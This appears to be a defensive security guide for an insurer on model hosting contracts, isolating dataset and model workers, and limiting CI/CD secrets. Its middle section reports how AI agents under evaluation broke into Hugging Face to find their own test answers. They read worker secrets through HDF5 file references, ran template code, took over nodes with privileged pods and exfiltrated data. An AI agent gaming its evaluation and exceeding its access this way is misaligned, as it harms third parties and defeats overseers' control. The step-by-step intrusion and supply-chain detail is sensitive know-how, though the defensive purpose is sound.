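An organisation that wants to use a model every day has four main choices. It can run the weights on machines it controls. It can rent a dedicated endpoint, where a host runs the organisation's chosen model on machines reserved for it. It can use a shared inference service, where many customers send requests to the same running copy of an open-weight model. Or it can use a proprietary API, where the developer keeps the weights and sells only the model's outputs.

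| Arrangement | What the host can see | What the host can change | Who holds the logs | If the host fails or replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own machines | No outside host, unless the machines are rented | Nothing in the model | The insurer | The insurer makes its own repairs, and the model stays the same |
| Dedicated endpoint | Letters, answers and uploaded weights | Machines and serving software; also the model, if it breaks the agreement | Usually both | The insurer moves its copy of the weights to another host |
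| Shared inference service | Letters and answers | Model version, compression, chat template and serving software | Mainly the host | Another host may offer the same weights, but answers can differ |
| Proprietary API | Letters and answers | Everything, including the weights | Mainly the host | The insurer has to choose and test a different model |

Encrypting a letter on its way to the host doesn't change the second column, because the host has to decrypt the letter before the model can process it. Some hosts offer confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory so the host's administrators can't read it. The customer then has to trust the processor's maker and check that the protection is switched on.

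A dedicated endpoint keeps the model fixed only if the customer pins a commit or uploads its own copy, such as the approved one from the internal registry.

Customers of a shared service don't receive the model file, so they can't check it with a hash. Two hosts can offer a model under the same name while one of them compresses the weights to save memory, which may change some answers. Developers of proprietary models often sell dated versions that stay fixed for a while, but eventually retire them. Some also sell the same model through several cloud companies, which helps if one of those companies has an outage but not if the developer withdraws the model.

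The insurer can watch for an unannounced replacement by sending the same 200 invented letters every night and counting the answers that change. If a new version sorts 3% of such letters differently, the chance that all 200 answers stay the same is about 0.2% (0.97²⁰⁰). Counting changed answers works better than measuring accuracy, which might hardly move if the new model corrects as many mistakes as it introduces. A hosted model's answers can vary slightly from day to day even without a replacement, so the insurer first needs to know how many changes are normal.

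An insurer that runs the model itself has to patch the serving software, guard the machine and keep somebody on call, so self-hosting is not automatically the safest choice. A team that leaves a notebook server open to the internet for a month may look after a model server just as badly, and a specialist host might do the job well.

### Contract terms worth asking for

If letters with medical details go to an outside host, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a written contract on how the host processes them, wherever the host is. German criminal law also binds staff at private health, accident and life insurers to secrecy, and requires them to bind outside providers who see such data to the same duty. Beyond these legal minimums, the insurer should ask for terms like these. The deadlines are suggestions.

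- The host uses letters and answers only to serve the insurer, and trains no models on them.
- It states where it stores them, for how long, and when it deletes them from logs and backups. This includes copies it keeps to check for abuse, since a promise not to train on data is not a promise not to store it.
- Its employees may open a letter only for stated reasons, and the host records each time they do.
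- It names every subcontractor that can see the data and gives notice before adding another.
- It keeps the chosen model version available and gives six months' notice before retiring it, with time to run the old and new versions side by side.
- It reports a suspected breach within 24 hours. The GDPR gives the insurer 72 hours to notify the authorities once it knows of a reportable breach, and a vague "promptly" from the host could delay the start of that work by weeks.
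- It supplies access logs for the insurer's account and either allows audits or provides an independent auditor's report.
- When the contract ends, it returns any fine-tuned weights and deletes its own copies.

If the insurer uses a gateway, it needs these terms from both the gateway's vendor and the model provider for every request, because both see the letter. The insurer also needs to know which provider receives each request, because a gateway that switches providers automatically during an outage could send a medical letter to a company with which the insurer has no agreement.

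A mid-sized insurer will rarely persuade a large provider to rewrite its standard terms, but it can compare the terms of different providers' business plans and withhold the letters from any provider whose terms fall short. A good contract gives the insurer earlier warning of a breach, less stored data for intruders to steal and a way to leave the provider, though it doesn't keep intruders out.

### What the insurer should do with its letters

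| Work | What an outside host receives | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting live letters | Nothing | Own machines | Load the approved copy from the internal registry |
| Fine-tuning on the archive | Nothing | Own machines | Keep the archive out of rented notebooks |
| Drafting replies | Full letters, some with medical details | Dedicated endpoint or proprietary API, once the contracts are in place | Terms with every company that sees the text; no automatic switch to other providers |
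| Notebook experiments | Anonymised letters | Rented service | Role limited to two folders, company login, automatic shutdown |
| Comparing new models | Invented letters | Any of the four | Separate key with a spending limit |
| Trying a public demo | Invented letters | Allowed | No keys and no company files |

The first two decisions are easy because the sorter is small enough to run on an ordinary server, and sending the letters to a host would save very little.

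Drafting replies is harder, and the insurer's current practice doesn't pass. The gateway is in the top supplier tier because the customer-service team already sends real letters through it. The insurer should stop sending letters that may contain medical details through the gateway until it has suitable terms from the gateway's vendor and all three model providers.

Holding back only the letters that the sorter assigns to the health-claims department would miss some letters that mention illnesses. In the approval test, the sorter scored 91% on its weakest department. If that department were health claims, about 90 of every 1,000 health-claims letters would go to another department and could still reach the gateway. Customers also mention illnesses when they cancel a policy or explain a late payment, and even a perfect sorter would send those letters to other departments.

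Removing names first would reduce the harm from a leak, but a rare diagnosis, a village and the date of an accident may still be enough to identify someone. The anonymised letters in the analysts' notebooks carry the same risk, which is why the table lists them as requiring a login.

If no provider accepts the terms, the insurer can draft replies with an open-weight model on its own machines. A model with 27 billion weights would need a much more expensive server than the sorter does. The insurer could start with a compressed version and have staff use invented letters to compare its drafts with those from the commercial models. It could then decide whether the difference in quality justifies the cost of the larger machine.

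## Isolating jobs that process outside models and datasets

The insurer's scan stage has to open files that nobody has approved yet, as does any job that converts a pickle file to safetensors, unpacks a downloaded dataset or previews its first rows. Engineers tend to assume that the programs running these jobs, called workers, only read data and are harmless. They are more careful with a CI/CD runner that tests code from strangers, because they expect some of that code to be hostile.

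A worker that processes outside models or datasets gives the people who wrote those files some influence over what it does, because loaders follow references to other files, fill in templates and sometimes import code. *Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) concludes that anyone who processes data from outside needs the same controls as for a CI runner. These controls are justified even if a worker, unlike a CI runner, executes strangers' code only when its software has a flaw. PyTorch and Transformers both turned out to have such a flaw within a single year, and isolation limits what an attacker can gain before a flaw is found and patched.

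### How a dataset preview opened Hugging Face's clusters

Hugging Face disclosed its July 2026 breach on 16 July and published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The intruders were AI agents running on OpenAI models under evaluation, and they were looking for the solutions to their own test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to the summary in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

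When a user uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's workers open it to show its first rows on the website. The dataset's configuration determines which files the workers read and how they read them. The agents started with no access to internal systems, but OpenAI reports that they had found 14 users' hub credentials in a public dataset and that these accounts could upload files.

The agents first put web addresses into a configuration, including that of the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives temporary credentials to machines that request them. Hugging Face's loading library checked each address against an allowlist and rejected them all, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026). The agents then used HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers. An HDF5 file can keep its raw data in a second file on the same disk, so the agents pointed theirs to the worker's own files.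 The allowlist covered web addresses but not local file paths, so the worker read the files and returned their contents as rows of the dataset.

One of the files was `/proc/self/environ`, which holds a Linux process's environment variables. Here they included cloud keys and a permanent database password. The agents also obtained the worker's source code and could learn from it how the worker handled configurations.

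The HDF5 route, one of the agents' two entry routes, ran no code, so a defender who watched only for unexpected programs would have missed the theft of the worker's secrets. The disclosure of 16 July had described both routes as code execution, which the later timeline corrected.

The second route did run code. It used fsspec, a Python library for reading files from many kinds of storage. The worker accepted a Jinja template in a field meant for a number and evaluated it without a sandbox, much as llama-cpp-python had done with chat templates until 2024. The template could run any Python code inside the worker. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 workers.

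Hugging Face runs these workers on a Kubernetes cluster, whose machines are called nodes. Each worker runs in a pod, a unit of one or more containers. Programs manage the cluster through the Kubernetes API and identify themselves with a service account token.

From inside a pod, the agents could now reach the metadata service, which the allowlist had previously blocked. They used it to get the node's credentials, authenticated to the Kubernetes API as that node and requested tokens for a storage driver. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) explains that the driver could create pods anywhere in the cluster, and that no policy rejected privileged pods, which have almost unrestricted access to their node. The agents created a privileged pod, took over its node and spread to eleven nodes.

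The table shows the main steps on 11 July. The time of the privileged pod comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the other times come from Delinea.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | Read the worker's service-account token | A way to identify themselves to the Kubernetes API |
| 19:53 | Created a privileged pod | Full control of a node |
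| 19:59 | Logged in to an internal database with the password from the worker's environment | Read access to the dataset service's records |
| 20:23–21:32 | Read the cluster's stored secrets | Many credentials, including 136 keys in one object |
| 21:23 | Used a stolen key to join the company's private network | A route to internal build systems |
| 22:43 | Used the credential of an internal connector | Administrator rights on two clusters within one second |

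Encrypting the stored secrets on disk would not have helped, because the Kubernetes API decrypts them for any caller with permission to read them. The last step worked because Hugging Face had given its connector, a service that arranges access to clusters, a single credential with unrestricted rights on every cluster. The agents went from holding a worker's token to accessing several clusters in about twelve and a half hours.

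### What the agents reached and what Hugging Face fixed

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names suggest test problems and solutions. The agents also read records of searches on the dataset service. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and noze reports that the company's published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. An organisation that loaded its models from an internal registry of copies made before 9 July would have been safe even if someone had altered the originals.

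OpenAI's account differs from Hugging Face's in several places.

| Question | Hugging Face, as reported by Delinea and noze | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How many clusters? | Administrator rights on most of those that shared the connector credential | Administrator-level access to one connected cluster, a privileged pod in another |
| What happened to internal code? | The agents had write access and opened a pull request, but a review found no unauthorised commits or branches | The agents downloaded four private repositories, changed one and started an automated job there; nothing reached production |
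| What did the agents do with forged identity tokens? | They read their own private datasets | They also downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account |

Some of these differences may come from what each company could see. For example, a later review might miss a branch that someone had already deleted. Until the companies reconcile their accounts, a defender should plan for the worse version wherever they differ.

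Hugging Face's network logs showed no bulk copying from the internal database, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that data could still have left. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a later investigation by Swarm traces based on public evidence, reports that the agents also searched the company's Slack messages.

Several access controls did work. Delinea reports that Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations on the credential store and cluster keys. The agents never reached the hub's main database, which accepted connections only from listed addresses on a private link. The node's cloud role didn't permit any of the changes the agents requested, although the destructive requests were only dry runs, which test permission without making the change. These controls didn't depend on anyone noticing the attack in time, which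 was an advantage because only 271 of the roughly 17,600 actions belonged to the phases in which the agents moved through the internal systems.

ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) lists the main repairs. Hugging Face stopped evaluating templates in dataset configurations, blocked the metadata service for all pods and gave each cluster its own connector credential. It also replaced every credential its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents hadn't entered, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch. The company had said in its first disclosure that it had closed both entry routes and tightened the rules on which pods its clusters accept.

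### Taking secrets and identities away from the worker

If the worker's environment had held no secrets, the HDF5 route would have returned only ordinary settings and source code, and the agents could not have used the database password at 19:59 unless they found it elsewhere. They could still have run code through the template flaw. Moving the secrets from environment variables to a file in the same container would have made little difference, because the HDF5 route could also return local files.

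Many workers use a credential to save their results. A worker can instead write its results to a folder, and a second program that never opens outside files can upload them. Another option is a proxy that adds the credential to a request after it leaves the worker. Tailscale, whose software ran the private network that the agents joined with a stolen key, recommends this approach and sells such a proxy. With a proxy, code in the worker can't copy the credential, but it can still send requests through the proxy, so the proxy should accept only the kinds of request the worker needs.

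Kubernetes puts a service-account token in every pod by default. An operator can switch this off with `automountServiceAccountToken: false`, and a worker that only converts files doesn't need the token. Disabling it would have stopped the agents' step at 10:10. According to OpenAI, the agents also used a worker's token to read the connector credential, so disabling it might also have closed their shortest route to the other clusters. They could still have requested the node's credentials from the metadata service.

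Blocking the metadata service would have denied them those credentials and therefore the route through the storage driver to the privileged pod. Delinea considers this the most effective single change in the chain, and it only requires changing settings. It would not have protected the secrets in the worker's environment or the worker's own token.

On Amazon's cloud, operators can require a session token for metadata requests and limit the reply carrying the token to one network hop. The reply then reaches the node but not an ordinary pod, which is one hop further away. trackr.live warns that pods sharing the node's network can still reach the metadata service, and that some storage drivers need it for certain functions. Operators should therefore try the block on a test cluster first. Monitoring is a poor substitute for blocking because a theft can look like routine use. AI workloads often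 have legitimate reasons to call the service, as Microsoft notes.

### Restricting files and network traffic

A read-only file system prevents code from changing the worker's software or leaving a program behind for the next job. It would not have stopped either entry route, since one only read files and the other could run code in memory. It might have hindered the control program that the agents downloaded to the workers, but Python can run a downloaded program without saving it. The setting is still worth using because it takes little effort. Limiting what the worker can read is more useful, and most workers need only their own software and one input folder.

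Restricting egress to a short list of destinations would have blocked some of the agents' channels, but not the one through Hugging Face. noze reports that the agents used text-sharing sites and more than a hundred single-use addresses on a public service for recording web requests. The restriction would have blocked both. But according to OpenAI, the control program also fetched commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded its results there. A worker that downloads datasets from the hub needs access to it, so this channel would have stayed open.

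Egress rules would not have stopped the first theft either, because the secrets left as an ordinary dataset preview. The rules work much better if another job fetches the files and the worker needs no connections. They also have to cover DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, because Swarm traces reports that the agents used DNS requests to get data out. The firewall must run outside the worker, where code that has taken over the worker can't switch it off.

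### Disposable workers in a separate account

If Hugging Face had destroyed each worker after one dataset, the control program would have stopped with it, and code from one dataset couldn't have remained in the worker until the next user's data arrived. But the stolen credentials would still have worked, and the agents could have uploaded another dataset to get another worker. Once they controlled the nodes, they also set up pods that restarted themselves, so deleting individual pods would not have removed them.

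Containers on the same node share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let code escape its container. A small virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder, but that alone would not have stopped these agents, because they took over the node by misusing permissions. A policy against privileged pods would have blocked the step at 19:53. But OpenAI describes the agents entering a privileged workload, and if that workload was already running, a policy on new pods would not have stopped them.

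Running the workers in their own cloud account and cluster would have limited the damage most. The agents could still have broken in and perhaps taken over every node there, but they wouldn't have found 136 keys for other production systems. The separation works only if no credential works in both environments. Hugging Face already had several clusters, but its shared connector credential undid much of the benefit.

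### The insurer's scan stage

In the insurer's first pipeline, a flaw like the one in Hugging Face's worker could have exposed all six secrets in a single read. The insurer can redesign the scan stage as follows.

1. The fetch job puts the model's files in quarantine, as before, and records their hashes.
2. A small controller program, which never reads the contents of the files, starts a new virtual machine in a cloud account that the insurer uses only for scanning.
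3. The controller attaches a read-only disk with a copy of one model's files. The machine has no secrets, cloud role, cluster token or network connection, and its metadata service is off.
4. The scanner runs as an ordinary user, with limits of ten minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory, so that a file designed to expand endlessly can't block the queue.
5. The scanner writes a short report with fixed fields to a second, empty disk. The controller checks the report's size and format, saves it and destroys the machine.

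The controller must also treat the report as outside data, since a malicious file may have influenced it. It should accept only expected values, such as a file name, a hash and a result code, and never evaluate the report's text as a template or display it as a web page.

Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in the scanner and places a file in `example-lab/short-text-base` that exploits it. The attacker's code can read the scanner's settings and the model's files, which are public anyway. Isolation protects the insurer's secrets because the code finds no credentials and has no connection for sending data out. But the code can still write "no problems found" in the report on its own file, so isolation can't guarantee that the scanner's result is correct.

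Scanning each model on a new machine at least prevents that code from falsifying reports on other models. The insurer can also rely on evidence from outside the machine. The fetch job has already left out pickle and Python files. The model later loads in a sandbox on a different machine, where the firewall records any attempted connection, and an attacker who controls the scanner can't edit those records.

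Because the scanner has no network connection, it can't download new detection rules, so the insurer has to build them into the machine's image, perhaps once a week. Each new machine may also take a minute to start, which hardly matters for a few models a month but would be a problem for a hub that receives thousands of uploads a day.

Settings like these can change by accident, so the insurer should test them after every update. A harmless test job can try to reach the metadata service, the Kubernetes API, a DNS server and the hub, and to change an input file. Every attempt should fail. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, also suggests putting a small sum written as a template into a data field. If the worker returns the answer instead of the original text, it is evaluating templates.

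Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, advises organisations to list every program that parses untrusted models or datasets. The insurer's list includes the conversion container and the sandbox for the first load, and both can use the same design as the scanner. The fine-tuning job can't use that design, because it loads the approved model alongside customers' letters and needs the training-data credential and the experiment-tracker key.

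## Separating secrets across build, training and release stages

The fine-tuning job needs only two of the six secrets, so the insurer can give it just those two. The insurer can also limit each of the other stages to the secrets that stage needs.

### How a job receives its secrets

An administrator enters each secret on the CI/CD system's settings page, and the system stores it encrypted. A workflow is a text file in the code repository that lists the jobs to run and the steps in each job. The system runs the workflow when an engineer changes the code.

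1. The system reads the workflow and assigns each job to a runner.
2. It decrypts the secrets that the job may use and sends them to the runner.
3. The runner starts the steps one after another and passes them the secrets, usually as environment variables.
4. Each step starts further programs, such as a package installer or a scanner, which inherit the same variables unless someone has removed them.

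Any program can read its own environment variables, so a malicious scanner can collect secrets stored there without exploiting a flaw. CI/CD systems replace secrets with asterisks in their logs, which prevents accidental leaks, but code can still encode a secret before printing it or send it straight to another server.

Some systems are stricter about step 3. CircleCI gives a project's variables to every job in the project, while GitHub Actions gives a step only the secrets that the workflow names for it. But the steps of a GitHub job share one machine. In March 2025 attackers altered `tj-actions/changed-files`, a ready-made step that more than 20,000 repositories used, and their code read other steps' secrets from the runner program's memory. A secret is therefore safe from a malicious step only if that step runs in a different job. Even separate jobs may not protect the secret if they share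 a long-lived runner, because the first job can leave a program running that reads the second job's secrets.

### From 36 pairs to 8

Six stages that each receive six secrets make 36 pairs of a stage and a secret. The insurer needs only 8 of them.

| Stage | Hub read token | Training data | Experiment tracker | Image registry | Signing identity | Deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
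| Fetch | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Scan | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Fine-tune | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | 2 |
| Evaluate | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | 2 |
| Package | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | 2 |
| Deploy | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | 1 |

A compromised scanner would have seen six secrets before the change and would see none after it. No stage now holds more than two.

The package stage is still the weakest, because a thief who steals both of its secrets can pass off another image as the insurer's. The insurer can split the stage into two jobs, one that builds and uploads the image and a small one that only signs the image's hash. That leaves eight pairs across seven jobs, but a malicious package in the build can no longer steal the signing identity.

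The insurer can also split the training-data credential in two, so that the fine-tuning job can read only the training letters and the evaluation job can read only the test letters. A compromised fine-tuning job then can't train the model on the test letters to pass the evaluation.

GitHub Actions can separate secrets into environments, which are named groups of secrets with rules about who may use them. The insurer creates one environment for each job that needs secrets, names it in that job's part of the workflow and deletes the old copies from the project-wide settings. Each environment should accept only workflows from the main branch, which holds the reviewed version of the code. Otherwise, anyone who can create a branch can add a workflow there that leaks the secrets.

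Separating secrets doesn't protect the files that pass from one stage to the next. If malicious code in the fine-tuning job alters the model, the package job will still sign it. The evaluation job should therefore record the hash of the model it tested, and the package job should accept only a model with that hash. This prevents a swap after evaluation, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor that was already there. Each job also needs permission to save its output, which the insurer can limit to adding files to one folder.

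### Credentials that a job gets by proving its identity

A stored secret can leak from the company that stores it. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) counts six suppliers that disclosed leaked secrets between 14 and 21 October 2026. One was Zeabur, a small hosting platform, where an attacker read about 3.2 million records of customers' environment variables from 321,810 accounts. Zeabur's own administrator tokens had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. The company had missed them when it replaced credentials after an earlier breach in August.

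Short-lived credentials leave much less for such a thief to find. They usually rely on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. The insurer's deploy job would use it as follows.

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token, which it can do only if the workflow grants it the permission `id-token: write`.
2. GitHub issues a signed statement that names the repository, the branch and the environment and expires within minutes.
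3. The job sends the statement to the insurer's cloud provider.
4. The provider checks GitHub's signature and compares the statement with a rule that the insurer wrote in advance. The rule might accept only the `production` environment of the repository `insurer/letter-sorter`.
5. If everything matches, the provider returns a credential that lasts an hour and permits only deployment.

The insurer should write the rule in step 4 narrowly, because a rule that accepts any repository or environment under the insurer's account could let an unrelated project's scan job obtain the deployment credential. The insurer should also grant the permission in step 1 to individual jobs, because a grant at the top of the workflow covers all of them.

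Trusted publishing lets maintainers release software packages without storing a permanent token. On PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages, a maintainer can register one repository and workflow as the package's publisher. PyPI then gives that workflow a token that expires after 15 minutes.

The insurer can probably replace four of its six secrets with short-lived credentials: the training-data, image-registry and deployment credentials, and the signing identity, for which Sigstore issues certificates that last minutes. The hub token and the tracker key will probably remain ordinary stored secrets, which leaves 3 of the 8 pairs with a permanent secret that could be stolen. Training runs that last for days need extra arrangements because an hour-long credential expires before they finish.

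As with a notebook's cloud role, a short-lived credential does little against an intruder who is still inside the job. The method also depends on the security of the CI/CD platform's signing key. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July forged identity tokens, and an intruder who could forge GitHub's tokens could impersonate any job.

### A hub token that opens little

The fetch job's fine-grained token can only read the repositories the job downloads. It should belong to a service account, an account created for a program instead of a person. An employee's token may gain access whenever the employee joins another team, and it may stop working when they leave.

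Public models usually need no token. The setting `HF_HUB_DISABLE_IMPLICIT_TOKEN=1` stops Hugging Face's libraries from automatically sending any token they find on the machine, so a job sends a token only when its code specifies one.

### Outside contributions and borrowed steps

CI/CD systems often test a pull request, which is a proposed change to a repository, by running the contributor's code before anyone has read it. When the pull request comes from a stranger's copy of a public repository, GitHub withholds the repository's secrets by default. However, workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` do receive them. GitHub intended this trigger for chores such as labelling pull requests, but some workflows use it to download and run the proposed code, which gives the stranger access to the secrets.

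Strangers can't propose changes to the insurer's private repository, but contractors, coding agents and programs that suggest package updates can. A package update brings in outside code even when an employee approves of it. Until an employee has reviewed these changes, they should run only in a test job that has no secrets.

Workflows also directly use code that others publish as ready-made steps, called actions. A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag such as `v2`. The action's owner can move that tag to different code at any time, so the insurer should pin each action to a full commit identifier.

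On 19 March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP used an Aqua Security service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy, the company's security scanner. The group also moved 75 of the 76 tags of the GitHub action that runs Trivy, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. Future AGI, an AI software company, gives the number as 76 of 77, citing GitHub's advisory. By either count, a workflow that referenced an old version by its tag almost certainly received the malicious code, while a workflow pinned to a commit did not.

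Pinning the action may not be enough, because some actions download the latest version of a tool when they run. The insurer has to pin the tool's version as well.

### How common these weaknesses are

The largest published survey, *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), analysed 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories.

- 99.8% of the workflows could change their repository, although most needed only to read it.
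- 23.7% ran on pull requests and used code from the repository, which gives an attacker a possible way to run their own.
- 97% of the repositories used at least one action from a creator whom GitHub had not verified.
- 18% used at least one action that lacked a security update.

The first figure is out of date because GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023, although older ones kept their settings. GitHub withholds secrets from most outside proposals, so the second figure doesn't mean that a quarter of workflows leaked them.

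Weaknesses that an attacker can definitely use are much rarer. *ARGUS* (Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues, 2023) describes a scanner that follows text an outsider controls, such as a pull request's title, through a workflow to see whether it ends up in a command. The scanner found critical flaws of this kind in 4,307 of 2,778,483 workflows, or about one in 645.

ARGUS found more than seven times as many of these flaws as two scanners that only looked for known patterns. A clean result from such a scanner is therefore weak evidence that a workflow is safe. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) compared nine scanners on 596 workflows and found that their results differed widely, partly because they define the same weakness differently.

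The insurer should still run one, because unpinned actions and excessive permissions are easy to find automatically and easy to fix. But these tools mostly read workflow files, which usually don't show that someone forgot to revoke a key or gave a token too much power. Both mistakes were decisive in LiteLLM's second compromise.

### March 2026: the scanner that could read the release keys

LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy to check their code for vulnerabilities. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, names three weaknesses that let the malicious version do so much damage.

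- All the steps of the pipeline, which ran on CircleCI, shared one environment.
- That environment held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to two registries of container images.
- The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a version.

The insurer's first pipeline had the first two of these weaknesses. Trivy ran, read the environment variables and passed the publishing credentials to the attackers, who used them on 24 March to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI: 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

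The malicious code collected environment variables, cloud keys, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The second version also included a `.pth` file, which Python can execute whenever it starts. The code could therefore steal secrets from a computer even if nobody used LiteLLM on it.

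The attackers bypassed the company's code repository, so a customer who read the source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM's official container image was also safe, because it installed pinned versions of its packages.

Any one of three changes would probably have prevented the release. Pinning Trivy would have kept the malicious version from running. If the scan job had held no secrets, there would have been none to steal. Short-lived publishing credentials would have helped if the theft took place during the original attack on Trivy, which ended at 20:38 UTC on 19 March according to Future AGI's timeline. The attackers published more than four and a half days later, by which time a 15-minute token would have expired.

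LiteLLM rebuilt the pipeline along these lines. Dholakia and Jaff describe four isolated environments, one each for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. They also planned the following:

- trusted publishing for PyPI and short-lived tokens for GitHub's image registry
- pinned packages and actions, with a waiting period before each upgrade
- signatures on releases, made with a program called Cosign
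- zizmor, a scanner for workflow files.

LiteLLM also deleted about 6,000 old branches so that attackers had fewer places to hide changes. The first version from the new pipeline, 1.83.0, came out on 30 March. The project added Scorecard and Allstar, two programs that check a repository's security settings, and began work on build provenance, a signed record of how a package was made.

Most of this already appears in the insurer's own matrix. The zizmor scanner is a limited improvement because it scans GitHub workflows and would not have examined the CircleCI configuration where Trivy ran.

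### October 2026: the owner's token

Seven months later the new pipeline itself built, signed and published a malicious version. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace this to 27 May, when someone at the company mistakenly committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal service that ran coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

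Overwriting a commit doesn't reliably remove it, because GitHub may keep the old version available to anyone who knows its identifier. LiteLLM's own account links to the old version in this case. The attackers used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

The agents' service needed a GitHub token to open pull requests. LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted token belonging to an owner of its GitHub organisation, so stealing the token gave the attackers control of every repository. GitHub did not require a second login factor, because it treats this type of token as proof that the user has already supplied one.

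The times below come mostly from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October | The attackers log in to the agents' service and copy the owner's token |
| 10 October, 22:11 | They add workflows to temporary branches, which send them the GitHub tokens of two engineers |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | They override the branch protection and point the release pipeline at a lookalike repository |
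| 21 October, 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 21 October, 11:46 | It publishes the container images |
| 21 October, 12:06 | A researcher from the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 21 October, 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 21 October, 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the images |

The lookalike repository was called `Berri-AI/litellm`. The real one is `BerriAI/litellm`.

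The attackers first tried to change LiteLLM's release pipeline through an ordinary proposal, but they couldn't get it approved because the repository allowed so few people to approve changes. They then used the owner's token to switch off that restriction, which was more conspicuous.

A release also needed approval. Normally an authorised engineer started it and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, approved it. Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release between them. The attackers had two engineers' tokens, so they started a release with one and approved it with the other.

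### Why the March hardening failed

LiteLLM wrote on the day of the attack that the attackers had to compromise "multiple independent security controls". The controls appear less independent in its later account, where Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would have let the attackers relax or remove the approval rule themselves. The branch protection, the approval rule and the pipeline's settings all depended on one account, so a single stolen token could defeat all three.

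The March repairs dealt with a malicious program inside the pipeline, but the October attackers had taken over the accounts that controlled it. The table shows how the main measures compare against both attacks.

| Measure | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| No secrets in the scan job | Would have stopped the theft | No effect |
| Pinned scanner | Would have kept out the malicious Trivy | No effect |
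| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would probably have expired before use | No effect, since the real pipeline did the publishing |
| Secrets available only to the main branch | No effect | Would have forced the attackers to change a setting before stealing more tokens |
| Limited token for the agents' service | No effect | Would have left the attackers able only to propose changes |
| Approval with a physical device | No effect on a direct upload to PyPI | Would have blocked the release until the attackers changed the rule |
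| Revoking the exposed key in May | Not relevant | Would have stopped the attack at the start |

The token for the agents' service was probably the easiest thing to get right. A service account that could only open pull requests in the repositories the agents worked on would have done the same job. LiteLLM had described the service as experimental, and experiments often don't get the reviews that a release pipeline does. The insurer should therefore include side projects, demos and coding agents when it lists which programs hold its credentials.

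### What LiteLLM changed

During the investigation, LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed all but one trusted account from its GitHub organisation. It also began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, whether or not there was evidence of theft.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and stopped using a stored key in November. Releases from 1.111.0-dev.3 onwards carry "keyless" signatures, which rely on a short-lived certificate for the workflow that made them. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) shows the signature check in a version from 4 December. The user's verification program must confirm that the signature came from `release.yml` on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository.

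Keyless signing removes a key that an intruder could copy and use elsewhere. It would not have exposed the October release as the attackers' work, because they used the real release workflow, which the signature would have correctly identified. A build record could have helped if it had listed the source repository and customers had checked that it was the right one.

LiteLLM also had to address the pressure that had led it to relax the approval rule. On 2 November, it announced changes to how often it publishes releases and a trial of a long-term version. Fewer urgent releases would leave less reason to drop a slow approval step, but the policy is too new to judge. Later that month, the company announced that the security firm Trail of Bits had helped it harden the software and that fixes were on the way.

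### How many organisations lost secrets

Estimates of the March attack's scale measure different things. The Next Web reports 500,000 potentially exposed credentials. paddo (2026), in *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*, reports that the security company CloudSEK later reconstructed the attack from stolen data the attackers had left in public, and found more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, gives the same number of organisations but writes more cautiously that the releases "may have exposed" their credentials.

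CloudSEK's numbers average about 170 pipelines per organisation, so a few very large companies may account for much of the total. An organisation's presence in the data is good evidence that a secret left its systems, but it doesn't establish that anyone used the secret.

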